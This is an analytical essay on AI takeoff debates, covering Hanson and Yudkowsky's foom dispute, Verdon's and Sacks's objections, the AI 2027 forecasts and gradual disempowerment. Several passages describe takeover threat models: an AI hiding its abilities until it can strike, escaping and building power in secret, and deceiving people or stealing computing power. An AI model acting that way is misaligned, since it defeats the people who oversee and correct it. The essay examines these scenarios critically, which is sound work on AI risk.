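In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "foom" in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mostly argued about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. The book's foreword explains "foom" as AI improving its own capabilities very quickly, which covers only the speed.

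Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson used Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as a real case. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a small group could ever improve its own tools faster than everyone else, this one had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements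 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team a little, but the thinking was still done by the same human brains, which nobody could rewrite. Writing and science had the same limitation. An AI that understood its own code could improve the part that does the improving, so each gain would make the next one easier to find. Hanson objected that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to make useful changes.

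Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far a leader pulls ahead. A lead tends to grow if early wins make later wins easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and to shrink if competitors copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few items, including how quickly a competitor can use its output in its further work. They disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

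At a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team adds a few deep insights to what other researchers have published and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because it contains so much, not because somebody planned it well. He thought a machine in a basement would start far behind unless it could somehow acquire what people already knew.

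So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Large, competing companies build the leading models by similar methods and train them on enormous amounts of human writing. But text is easy to copy, so a machine can learn much of what people know without taking the centuries they took to discover it. Hanson was right that AI would need human knowledge, but that need has not held AI back for long.

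Hanson also expected rapid growth without foom. He believed that the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry had each made the economy grow a hundred or more times faster, and he predicted that the next such change would bring a world economy that doubles every month to a year. If it doubled every month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He called Yudkowsky's scenario "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against". People who cite Hanson against foom are therefore citing an argument against a single runaway project, not against explosive growth or work on the danger.

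### What Yudkowsky defended

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the dispute as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, how much more intelligence does it gain, and how soon? He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces through fission. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

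In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. With the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had emerged at once. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues could shut the reactor down after 28 minutes because they understood the effect of the delay and had kept the reaction in the slow range.

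For AI, the delay is the time an improvement takes to become useful. A new chip factory takes years to help, while better code can immediately help write more code. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one that returns 100-fold in a year, provided the gains can be reinvested, because the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold over the year.

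Yudkowsky used the same number, k, to describe three futures. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 and AI quickly runs out of worthwhile improvements. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the economy gradually, a view he roughly attributed to Hanson. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the gains return quickly. Yudkowsky expected the explosion, and his account of it treated the five claims differently.

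He defended the idea of a fast takeoff, but was less specific about its speed than his critics tend to suppose. He thought superintelligence might arrive "months or years, or days or seconds" after sustained self-improvement began. In any of these cases, he thought plans that relied on people noticing what an AI was doing and restraining it were unlikely to work in the long run.

He also argued that a self-improving system will either get stuck without human help, as every AI had done by 2013, or break through into rapid growth. Few systems would improve slowly and steadily in between. Much of his evidence came from human evolution, which had not needed ten times as long for each further step in intelligence. Years later, in his debate with Christiano, he relied on the leap from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains led to language, mathematics and spaceships.

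*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's reply. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a large gain could have been available from a simple change. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they would be unlikely to overlook such a gain. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Christiano's argument seriously weakens the evolutionary case for a jump, but it does much less to weaken the case for fast progress, because he also expects AI that improves AI to produce runaway growth.

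Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single AI project to pull ahead, but he didn't insist on it. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which helped persuade him that many AIs advancing together was "not completely unthinkable". He didn't find this comforting, because one AI could pass a discovery to another but nobody could install it in a human brain, so people would tend to be left out anyway.

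Physical power was central to his scenario. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no such factories have followed, which is evidence that protein folding was not the last great obstacle. However, AlphaFold is a specialised tool that does not redesign itself or pursue its own plans, so its success is only a weak test of the rest of the scenario.

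He wrote that an AI's changes to its own code would at some point "hit a ceiling", so unlimited growth is the one claim he did not make. He considered growth beyond nanotechnology mostly irrelevant to policy, because the AI would already be too powerful to oppose. He also warned that nobody can reliably predict the limits of what a smarter agent could do, since it would look for possibilities that people had missed, perhaps even in physics. So he thought the ceiling was unknown and probably very high.

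He also thought that foom, or a hard takeoff, could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals.

A critic who says that Yudkowsky expects one AI to take off suddenly and build nanotechnology is summarising him fairly. The critic would be caricaturing him by adding that he was sure it would happen overnight, or that his argument required infinite growth. It is also unfair to attribute his scenario to everyone who worries about AI.

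### Verdon's nanobots

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon said that many of his opponents expect "an inflection point" when AI reaches human level, after which it will suddenly understand how to manipulate matter at the nanoscale and assemble nanobots. Verdon, who had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, said "it's much harder than they think" because an AI must first gather a great deal of costly data from experiments or simulations.

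This is a mostly fair description of Yudkowsky's view, which includes both the sudden change and the nanotechnology. Verdon's main error is tying the start of the explosion to human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought it could begin once an AI was good enough at improving AI, even if it was still poor at other things, such as manipulating people. He also left a period of unknown length between the start of the explosion and nanotechnology.

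Verdon objects to the claim that an AI would quickly gain physical power, and his experience gives the objection some weight. If he is right, a superhuman AI might need years of laboratory work before it could build molecular machines. Until then it would depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which would give them more chances to notice a problem and intervene.

Slow chemistry does not refute the other claims. An AI can test a change to its code by running the code, so its progress inside a data centre need not wait for chemistry experiments. One company could still get far ahead of its rivals in software in the meantime. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI buys or steals a great deal of extra computing power before it makes any molecules. Such an AI might also pay people to do physical work for it, or deceive them into doing it.

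In the same interview, Verdon said he asks people who expect AI to cause human extinction to trace the chain of events and give a probability for each step. He said he very often finds a step that is physically impossible or highly unlikely. The request is sensible, but an unlikely step makes only the chains that contain it unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster through nanobots has a 1% chance and a disaster by some other route has a 10% chance. Proving nanobots impossible would then reduce the danger from about 11% to 10%.

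### Sacks and the clustering models

David Sacks had better evidence than Verdon, but he drew a broader conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his August 2025 post, in which he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

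Instead, he saw the leading models clustering around similar benchmark scores and companies repeatedly leapfrogging one another, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". The models were also specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas in a rapid take-off one of them was supposed to become all-knowing. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and he thought open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

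The small gaps between competitors are evidence mainly against the claim that takeoff happens in one project. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with secret insights, and no such team had appeared. The clustering also counts somewhat against sudden jumps, because a company that had made a large one should have pulled ahead of the others, at least for a while. But it has no bearing on nanotechnology or ceilings, and it is much weaker evidence about speed than Sacks supposed.

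The evidence also came too early to test Yudkowsky's prediction. He expected an AI to pull away once it could sustain its own improvement, and every system before then to need outside help. Sacks himself observed that people still had to prompt the models heavily and check their output, and that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. By his description, the models had not yet reached the point at which Yudkowsky expected the explosion to start.

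Sacks could fairly reply that a prediction is worthless if believers can always say its conditions have not yet been met. Believers should say in advance what evidence would count against their prediction. One reasonable test is whether AI speeds up AI research, and newer evidence on that question counts against Sacks. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

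Sacks could also compare only released models. If a leader keeps its best model for internal use and releases it only when a rival catches up, the race will look close to the public no matter how far ahead the leader is.

The post had a friendly reception. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen said he was pleased with GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, but that it did not support the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". Accelerationists should find this uncomfortable, because any evidence against the frightening future from clustering and steady improvement also counts against the wonderful one.

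Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* mainly concluded that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched, which is closer to what the evidence supports than "Doomer narratives were wrong". It added that newcomers can displace leading technology companies, as Google did in a search market that had seemed settled. But that example also gives some support to the fear of one dominant model, because Google entered a field with several competitors and came to dominate it.

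Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, repeated Sacks's description of the doomer view as a belief in one model's runaway takeoff. Lichtenberg countered Sacks's optimism about jobs with a survey that found a 140% rise in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". None of the three asked whether the whole field might be speeding up together.

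### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one a fixed time behind the other. The leader is ahead by however much capability grows in that time.

| Lag | Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Growth of both laboratories in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 1.4 times | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 times | 16-fold |
| 4 months | 12 months | 1.26 times | 2-fold |
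| 1 month | 3 months | 1.26 times | 16-fold |

In the last two rows the laboratories are equally close together, but in one case they improve eight times as much in a year as in the other. The gap indicates the speed only if the lag is also known, and Sacks did not estimate the lag. For example, if rivals are six months behind and the leader is only 1.4 times as capable, capability must be doubling about once a year.

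Companies can also leapfrog each other when progress is very fast. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, with a new one every three months that is twice as capable as the last. A year after the first release, the lead has changed hands four times and the best model is 16 times as capable as the first. So Sacks was wrong that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff, though it shouldn't be possible once one company has won.

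Close competition today does not guarantee close competition later, because a fixed lag becomes a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Yudkowsky considered a rival only seven days behind. The leader would be about 1% more capable if capability doubled once a year, but 128 times as capable if it came to double every day. His argument for a single winner depends on a late burst of growth of this kind, and a close race beforehand is little evidence of whether one will come.

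Sacks allowed for some of this, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee capabilities would remain so decentralised. Less than a year later, Verdon complained that OpenAI and xAI had no model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. METR's later estimate for all developers suggests that the whole field sped up too.

### The dangers that need no runaway leader

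When Sacks treated a single self-improving model as the whole doomer narrative, he left out the other main school of AI safety. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff with many participants and still thinks it could end in catastrophe. In 2022, Alexander reported that Christiano also gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

Gradual takeoff has its own problems. Alexander expects it to be as muddled and hard to control as politics and economic competition usually are. There would be many chances to influence events but nobody in charge of them, whereas in a sudden takeoff one careful team might at least get everything right.

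Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. Such a balance may well prevent one company or government from controlling everyone, the outcome Sacks fears most. But a balance among AI systems protects people only if people remain an important part of it. European empires fought one another for centuries, but their rivalry did little to protect the people they colonised. Safety researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the possibility that people lose influence in this way without any AI seizing power.

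Competition can also make each participant less careful. Yudkowsky noted that a project that insists on verifying every change an AI makes to itself will fall behind less cautious rivals. In the example above, where capability doubles every three months, if a laboratory pauses for three months to check its work, its rival's systems become twice as capable in the meantime. A regulator that needs a year to respond falls behind every laboratory, even if no laboratory gets far ahead of the others.

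The table shows how much of the worry survives if an accelerationist refutes one of the five claims.

| Claim | Who held it | What refuting it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | Yudkowsky; Good by implication, though he gave no duration; Hanson expected very fast growth, but across the whole economy | A gradual takeoff that people still fail to control |
| It is discontinuous | Yudkowsky; Christiano thought it less likely than not | A smooth rise that is too steep to correct |
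| It happens in one project | Yudkowsky leaned this way; Hanson gave it a small chance | Many competitors that advance quickly together |
| It quickly yields physical power | Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI that acts through software and through people |
| It has no practical ceiling | None of them; Yudkowsky thought the ceiling was unknown and probably very high | A takeoff that stops eventually, but far above human level |

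## How have safety advocates blurred the same distinctions?

Sacks was wrong to treat a runaway leader as the whole safety argument, but safety advocates had made that mistake easier to make. They use "slow" and "fast" in ways that outsiders can hardly follow, and some have carelessly described what accelerationists hope for.

### "Slow" and "fast"

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff included the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that if takeoff is slow, AI will already be changing the world substantially before superintelligence arrives. When Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021, he called this phrasing "disingenuous". Christiano was counting back from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky counted forward from the present and pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later.

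Suppose one person expects superintelligence in 2030 with almost no warning. Another expects AI to start transforming the economy in 2032 and superintelligence to follow in 2040. The second person expects eight years of upheaval before superintelligence, while the first expects almost none. But the second person also expects the upheaval to start two years later. Counting back from superintelligence and counting forward from today are both legitimate, but the heading doesn't make clear which Christiano was doing.

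The word "fast" is no clearer. In a 2023 exchange, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes said he probably expected a fast takeoff, meaning that the singularity would come less than two years after people generally knew how AGI algorithms work. He wasn't sure whether that counted as fast, and said, "I dunno the definitions". His two-year period also starts before anyone has built AGI.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post that many people have used as an introduction, Alexander describes slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve" and fast takeoff as "sudden FOOM", as if speed and suddenness were the same thing. Yet he also says that the process Yudkowsky expects could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. He then says that before a fast takeoff, conventional opinion will still put transformative AI thirty years away.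 This last claim is about public expectations, and a takeoff could be fast even if people saw it coming.

People who hear "slow" will naturally think of something safe, particularly when Alexander says there will be "time to prepare". Yudkowsky encouraged people to hear "fast" as "overnight" when he wrote in 2021 that he expected ordinary growth until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was exaggerating, since he had elsewhere allowed for a takeoff of years. But someone who remembers that line and then watches AI improve for several years may conclude that fast takeoff has been ruled out, leaving only slow takeoff, which they assume is safe.

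An AI's capabilities can also grow smoothly while its behaviour changes suddenly. Alexander imagines a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year and then strike. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will wait, while one that can hide everything may act, and that the two stages might be only hours apart. A smooth benchmark curve would not rule out such an attack, but an advocate would be wrong to call the attack a discontinuity in capability, because only the AI's behaviour would have changed suddenly.

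### What did e/acc want?

In July 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked for good critiques of e/acc on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write. He said e/acc's adherents encouraged AGI development at maximum speed, "including a fast takeoff towards ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Commenters argued about whether e/acc deserved any attention and accused Verdon of worshipping entropy, but they did not question Miller's claim about takeoff.

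Verdon expressed his doubts about a fast takeoff on the Lex Fridman Podcast five months later, so Miller could not have known of them. Miller also had some excuse for assuming the opposite. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord had said they wanted to hasten a "singularity", a word many people in AI associate with an intelligence explosion. They also described consciousness as a "simple phase transition" that more scale could produce. Physicists use "phase transition" for changes such as water freezing, so the term readily suggests an abrupt change.

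Still, the notes don't support what Miller wrote. Someone can want AGI as soon as possible and also hope that the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes thirty years. Verdon had a practical reason to prefer a slow transition, because he was counting on open models to keep up with the leading company.

Verdon does not speak for everyone who uses the label, and Miller may have met adherents who did hope for a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz was more careful with a different accusation, writing in December 2023 that Verdon was content to risk human extinction but that surveys suggested only about 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles agreed. A commenter still complained that Mowshowitz had spent too long on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed.

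### From "AGI soon" to "no time to react"

Even if AGI is near, people will have no time to react once it arrives only if takeoff is short and their response is slow. Readers often assume these two conditions even when they are unstated, and two publications from 2025 show how easily this happens.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain might develop superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises the takeoff as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is very fast but not overnight. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, so they are within the same takeoff.

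The early part of the story contains no great jump in computing power either. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, which came out nearly three years earlier. OpenBrain's main model of late 2025 takes 200 times as much as GPT-4, and it also comes nearly three years after its predecessor. The second increase is larger, but it puts the model less than a year ahead of the earlier trend.

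The scenario evidently leaves room for people to react, since it has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", that branch from roughly the same premises. But they would have little time. The whole takeoff would be over in less than the 40 months between the EU's AI Act and its first duties for high-risk AI systems.

The date AI 2027 gave for AGI caused more trouble than the takeoff speed it described. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they also described it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

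Those statements are compatible. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 43% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and AGI has a 70% chance of arriving after 2027. Few people who see only the title *AI 2027* will guess that its authors thought 2027 was probably too early.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland said they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, since detail makes a story less likely to come true but can make it more useful.

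The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* as a way to notice important questions, and said that "nobody has a crystal ball". Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, instead emphasised how well Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had turned out. That record was relevant, but emphasising it encouraged people to read the new scenario as a prophecy.

The press later made a different mistake, treating a date for building very capable AI as a date for the end of the world. When AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction" of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that this and other articles contained "substantial errors". The group had reason to complain, though it had chosen to put a year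 in the title of *AI 2027* without a probability.

### What happened to the forecasts

The dates moved later for most of a year and then moved earlier again. The table combines Kokotajlo's medians from the AI Futures Project with forecasts from its later updates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
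| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors of the update |

The rows aren't a single series, because the milestones differ. The April entry, taken from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is for full automation of coding, which should come before a superhuman AI researcher. The superhuman researcher milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Critics and supporters who compare the December 2030 and mid-2028 dates directly would both overstate how far Kokotajlo moved.

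In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They calculated that if this pace continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. The slower pace would delay the takeoff and lengthen it from one year to about a year and a half.

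By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, and the forecast dates had moved slightly closer. It had also changed its model to allow for the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements take effect, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasters that year, gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the takeoff last at least six months.

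The same update specified that the forecast dates would from then on assume that AI developed as fast as was technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. The forecasters admitted that previously "we hadn't thought much about this", and that some of them had been making this assumption although their supplementary materials implied the opposite. Until August, readers could not tell whether a later date meant that AI was harder to build or that people were likely to delay it.

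METR's report on Anthropic then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

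The full title of that update says it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". The title omits the condition about a slowdown and is bolder than the forecast for white-collar work. A year after having to explain what *AI 2027* meant, the authors wrote another title likely to mislead people in the same way.

### A book without a date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They do not predict when someone will build it. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

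Their main argument depends on a threshold, the point at which AI becomes able to defeat humanity. People can learn from AI's failures before that point, but a serious failure after it is final, so safety methods have to work the first time they really matter. AI could cross the threshold after years of smooth progress. But in their illustrative story, an AI called Sable becomes much more capable after its developers change how they run it, then escapes and builds power in secret. Readers may easily mistake this jump in capability for a premise of the argument.

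In her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the case relied on a sudden takeoff but included hardly any defense of one. Supporters replied that the threshold was enough to support the case. Both were partly right. Smooth progress does not remove the threshold, but it affects the chance of crossing it safely. Tests on the last harmless system are quite useful if it closely resembles the first dangerous one, but they may be of very little use if the two are very different or if the AI is hiding what it can do.

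Readers who combine the titles *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may come away with the prediction that everyone will die in 2027, which appears in neither work.

### Did the theory change?

Accelerationists' more serious complaint is that safety advocates predicted a sudden takeoff, watched AI improve gradually over successive public releases, and then came up with a new theory in which gradual progress is just as deadly.

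This is wrong as a history of the whole field, because the gradual theory existed before there was any failed prediction for it to rescue. Christiano published his essay on slow takeoff in February 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT and more than seven before Sacks declared the doomer narratives wrong. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes people slowly losing influence as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure but not quite what people want.

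Yudkowsky had also refused to make everything depend on speed. In a 2023 debate with George Hotz, a programmer who favours open AI development, Hotz kept asking about timing and doubling times. Yudkowsky asked why they mattered. Hotz gave a good reply, that they tell people when to shut AI down, but Yudkowsky said nobody would know exactly when dangerous AI was about to arrive. They agreed that growth would not be strictly hyperbolic, though Yudkowsky thought it might come close.

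*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how AI could be dangerous without a sudden jump in capabilities. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people lose some bargaining power with each one, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

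The losses can reinforce one another. A state that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can spend money to shape the law and public opinion. The paper compares this with countries that live off oil, whose rulers depend less on taxing the population and often neglect it. Eventually people might be unable to regain control, even though no single system seized it.

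One objection is that democracies already look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and the state that pays them still depends on other people to staff and defend it. The argument is weaker on how likely the outcome is, because it relies mostly on incentives and historical comparisons. Voters might notice what was happening and tax AI companies heavily while they still could.

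It nevertheless directly answers Verdon, who relies on people to keep running the AI systems that are useful to them. He also told Fridman that people "may dilute ourselves" among many AI workers. If AI systems come to do most of the buying and managing too, they will increasingly decide which systems keep running. People could have decades to respond and still fail, because their power to respond would keep shrinking.

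### Where the charge holds

The charge is stronger against individuals than against the whole field. A supporter of slow takeoff made it well in the 2023 exchange with Byrnes, complaining that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, would not accept AI's growing usefulness as evidence against their view.

He suggested a rough way to score the two views. It assumes that, on the fast view, yearly revenue from general AI will peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before takeoff, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. On the slow view, revenue will pass through the whole range. Once revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six possible steps for the peak are ruled out, so someone who began with even odds should give the slow view 60%. At $100 billion, they should give it 75%.

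Byrnes replied that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about the revenue of systems that weren't AGI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. His critic should not have attributed a revenue prediction to him. But Byrnes also said he did not expect AI to transform the world until developers built something importantly different from today's language models. The critic was right that enough revenue from language models would count against that prediction, even if his six equal steps were arbitrary.

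Yudkowsky has admitted that AI became capable across many fields much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He also says that he confidently expects foom only once AI is well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and that he is less sure about anything below that. He states his confidence honestly, but if he is right, the decisive test of his prediction will come too late to help anyone.

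An estimate of the chance of disaster should change when the assumptions behind it change. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a 50% chance, and thinks disaster is 80% likely if takeoff is sudden and 30% likely if it is gradual, which makes the overall chance of disaster 55%. If they later lower the chance of a sudden takeoff to 20%, the total should fall to 40%. They can keep the 55% only if they have found new reasons to fear a gradual takeoff, and they should name them. *Gradual Disempowerment* might supply some, but not for someone who had already counted them in the 30%.

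The same applies to policy. In 2022 Alexander wrote that the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on helping governments and companies steer what is coming. An organisation that funded years of theory because it expected only one blind attempt should have changed its spending if it stopped expecting that. Someone who wanted a permanent ban on large training runs because foom would give no warning needs another argument once they expect warnings. Other arguments include theft, misuse and the slow loss of human influence, but some of these support a temporary pause or stricter testing better than a permanent ban.

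Lifland and colleagues made their reasoning easier to check. They wrote in November that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development, because companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If 2027 passes without one and nobody has slowed development, that argument for urgency will be weaker, and they will have to revise the policy or defend it on other grounds.

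## How can an accelerationist resolve the tension?

Accelerationists who look forward to imminent AGI usually want to believe three things at once:

- AI will transform the world soon.
- People should speed that up.
- People can correct mistakes along the way.

These beliefs don't contradict one another, but the first two leave less time to correct mistakes. Suppose the transformation amounts to ten doublings of AI capability, and people need two years to correct a serious mistake. If the transformation takes twenty years, capability doubles once during each correction. If it takes five years, capability grows 16-fold during each correction. If enthusiasts shorten the five years to two and a half, it grows 256-fold.

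There are at least five ways out. All of them have serious defenders, though not all the defenders are accelerationists.

### Expect a slower transformation

An accelerationist can keep faith in correction by accepting that the transformation will take decades. The best-known case for that timescale is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are not accelerationists. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" even though both were transformative.

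"AI as Normal Technology" argues that inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt the products happen on different timescales. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole plants around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

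Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on how slowly organisations change, so it doesn't require AI models to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually picture it, an incoherent idea. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, roughly the ability to absorb harm and recover. Resilience involves correcting mistakes as they happen, which is much easier over decades.

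But if adoption is the bottleneck, faster research at the leading companies does little good. Suppose hospitals take ten years to adopt a diagnostic system. Releasing it three months earlier saves three months, while helping hospitals adopt it in eight saves two years. Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths would then apply mainly to hospital procurement and hardly at all to the next training run. The claim that adoption is the bottleneck is also weakest inside the AI companies, which can use their own tools at once.

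The founders of Mechanize have fairly long timelines for AGI and are enthusiastic about speeding it up. Matthew Barnett, who collected the definitions of takeoff in 2020, started the company in 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. All three had worked at Epoch AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models to do ordinary jobs, and says it aims to automate the whole economy.

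They doubt that explosive AI progress will come from a few research laboratories. AI research needs computing power and experience from real use as well as clever researchers, so they expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They still take explosive growth seriously. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu judged it plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

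Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier. In April 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that he expected AI to be able to replace remote workers around 2045. His more recent median for full automation, a different milestone, is 2040, which leaves time for several rounds of correction. But he also thinks an intelligence explosion is possible before 2029, which would leave time for hardly any, and a sensible policy has to work in both cases.

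If Mechanize succeeds, it will also shorten the period its founders are counting on. Their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that incentives, much more than deliberate choices, determine which technologies people build, and that full automation will come whether or not any one country wants it. If people have so little control over which technologies get built, they can't rely on avoiding mistakes either.

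### Accept machine successors

An accelerationist who doesn't need humans to stay in charge can drop the demand for human correction. The 2022 e/acc notes lean this way by expressing indifference to whether intelligence is biological. Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom Andreessen took the term "techno-capital machine", went much further in his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, where he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

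Land later argued for welcoming this. Many safety researchers think a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. Land replied that such a machine would lose to one that used its intelligence mainly to become more intelligent. Competition would therefore favour minds that value thinking itself, and tying them to human purposes would only hold them back. A gentler version is that AI systems are like children, whose parents hope they will do well but don't expect to control them forever.

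This removes the conflict between speed and human correction, but most people do not want machines to replace them, and nobody in e/acc can consent on their behalf. The idea may not be popular even within the movement, judging by the surveys of e/acc supporters that Mowshowitz cited.

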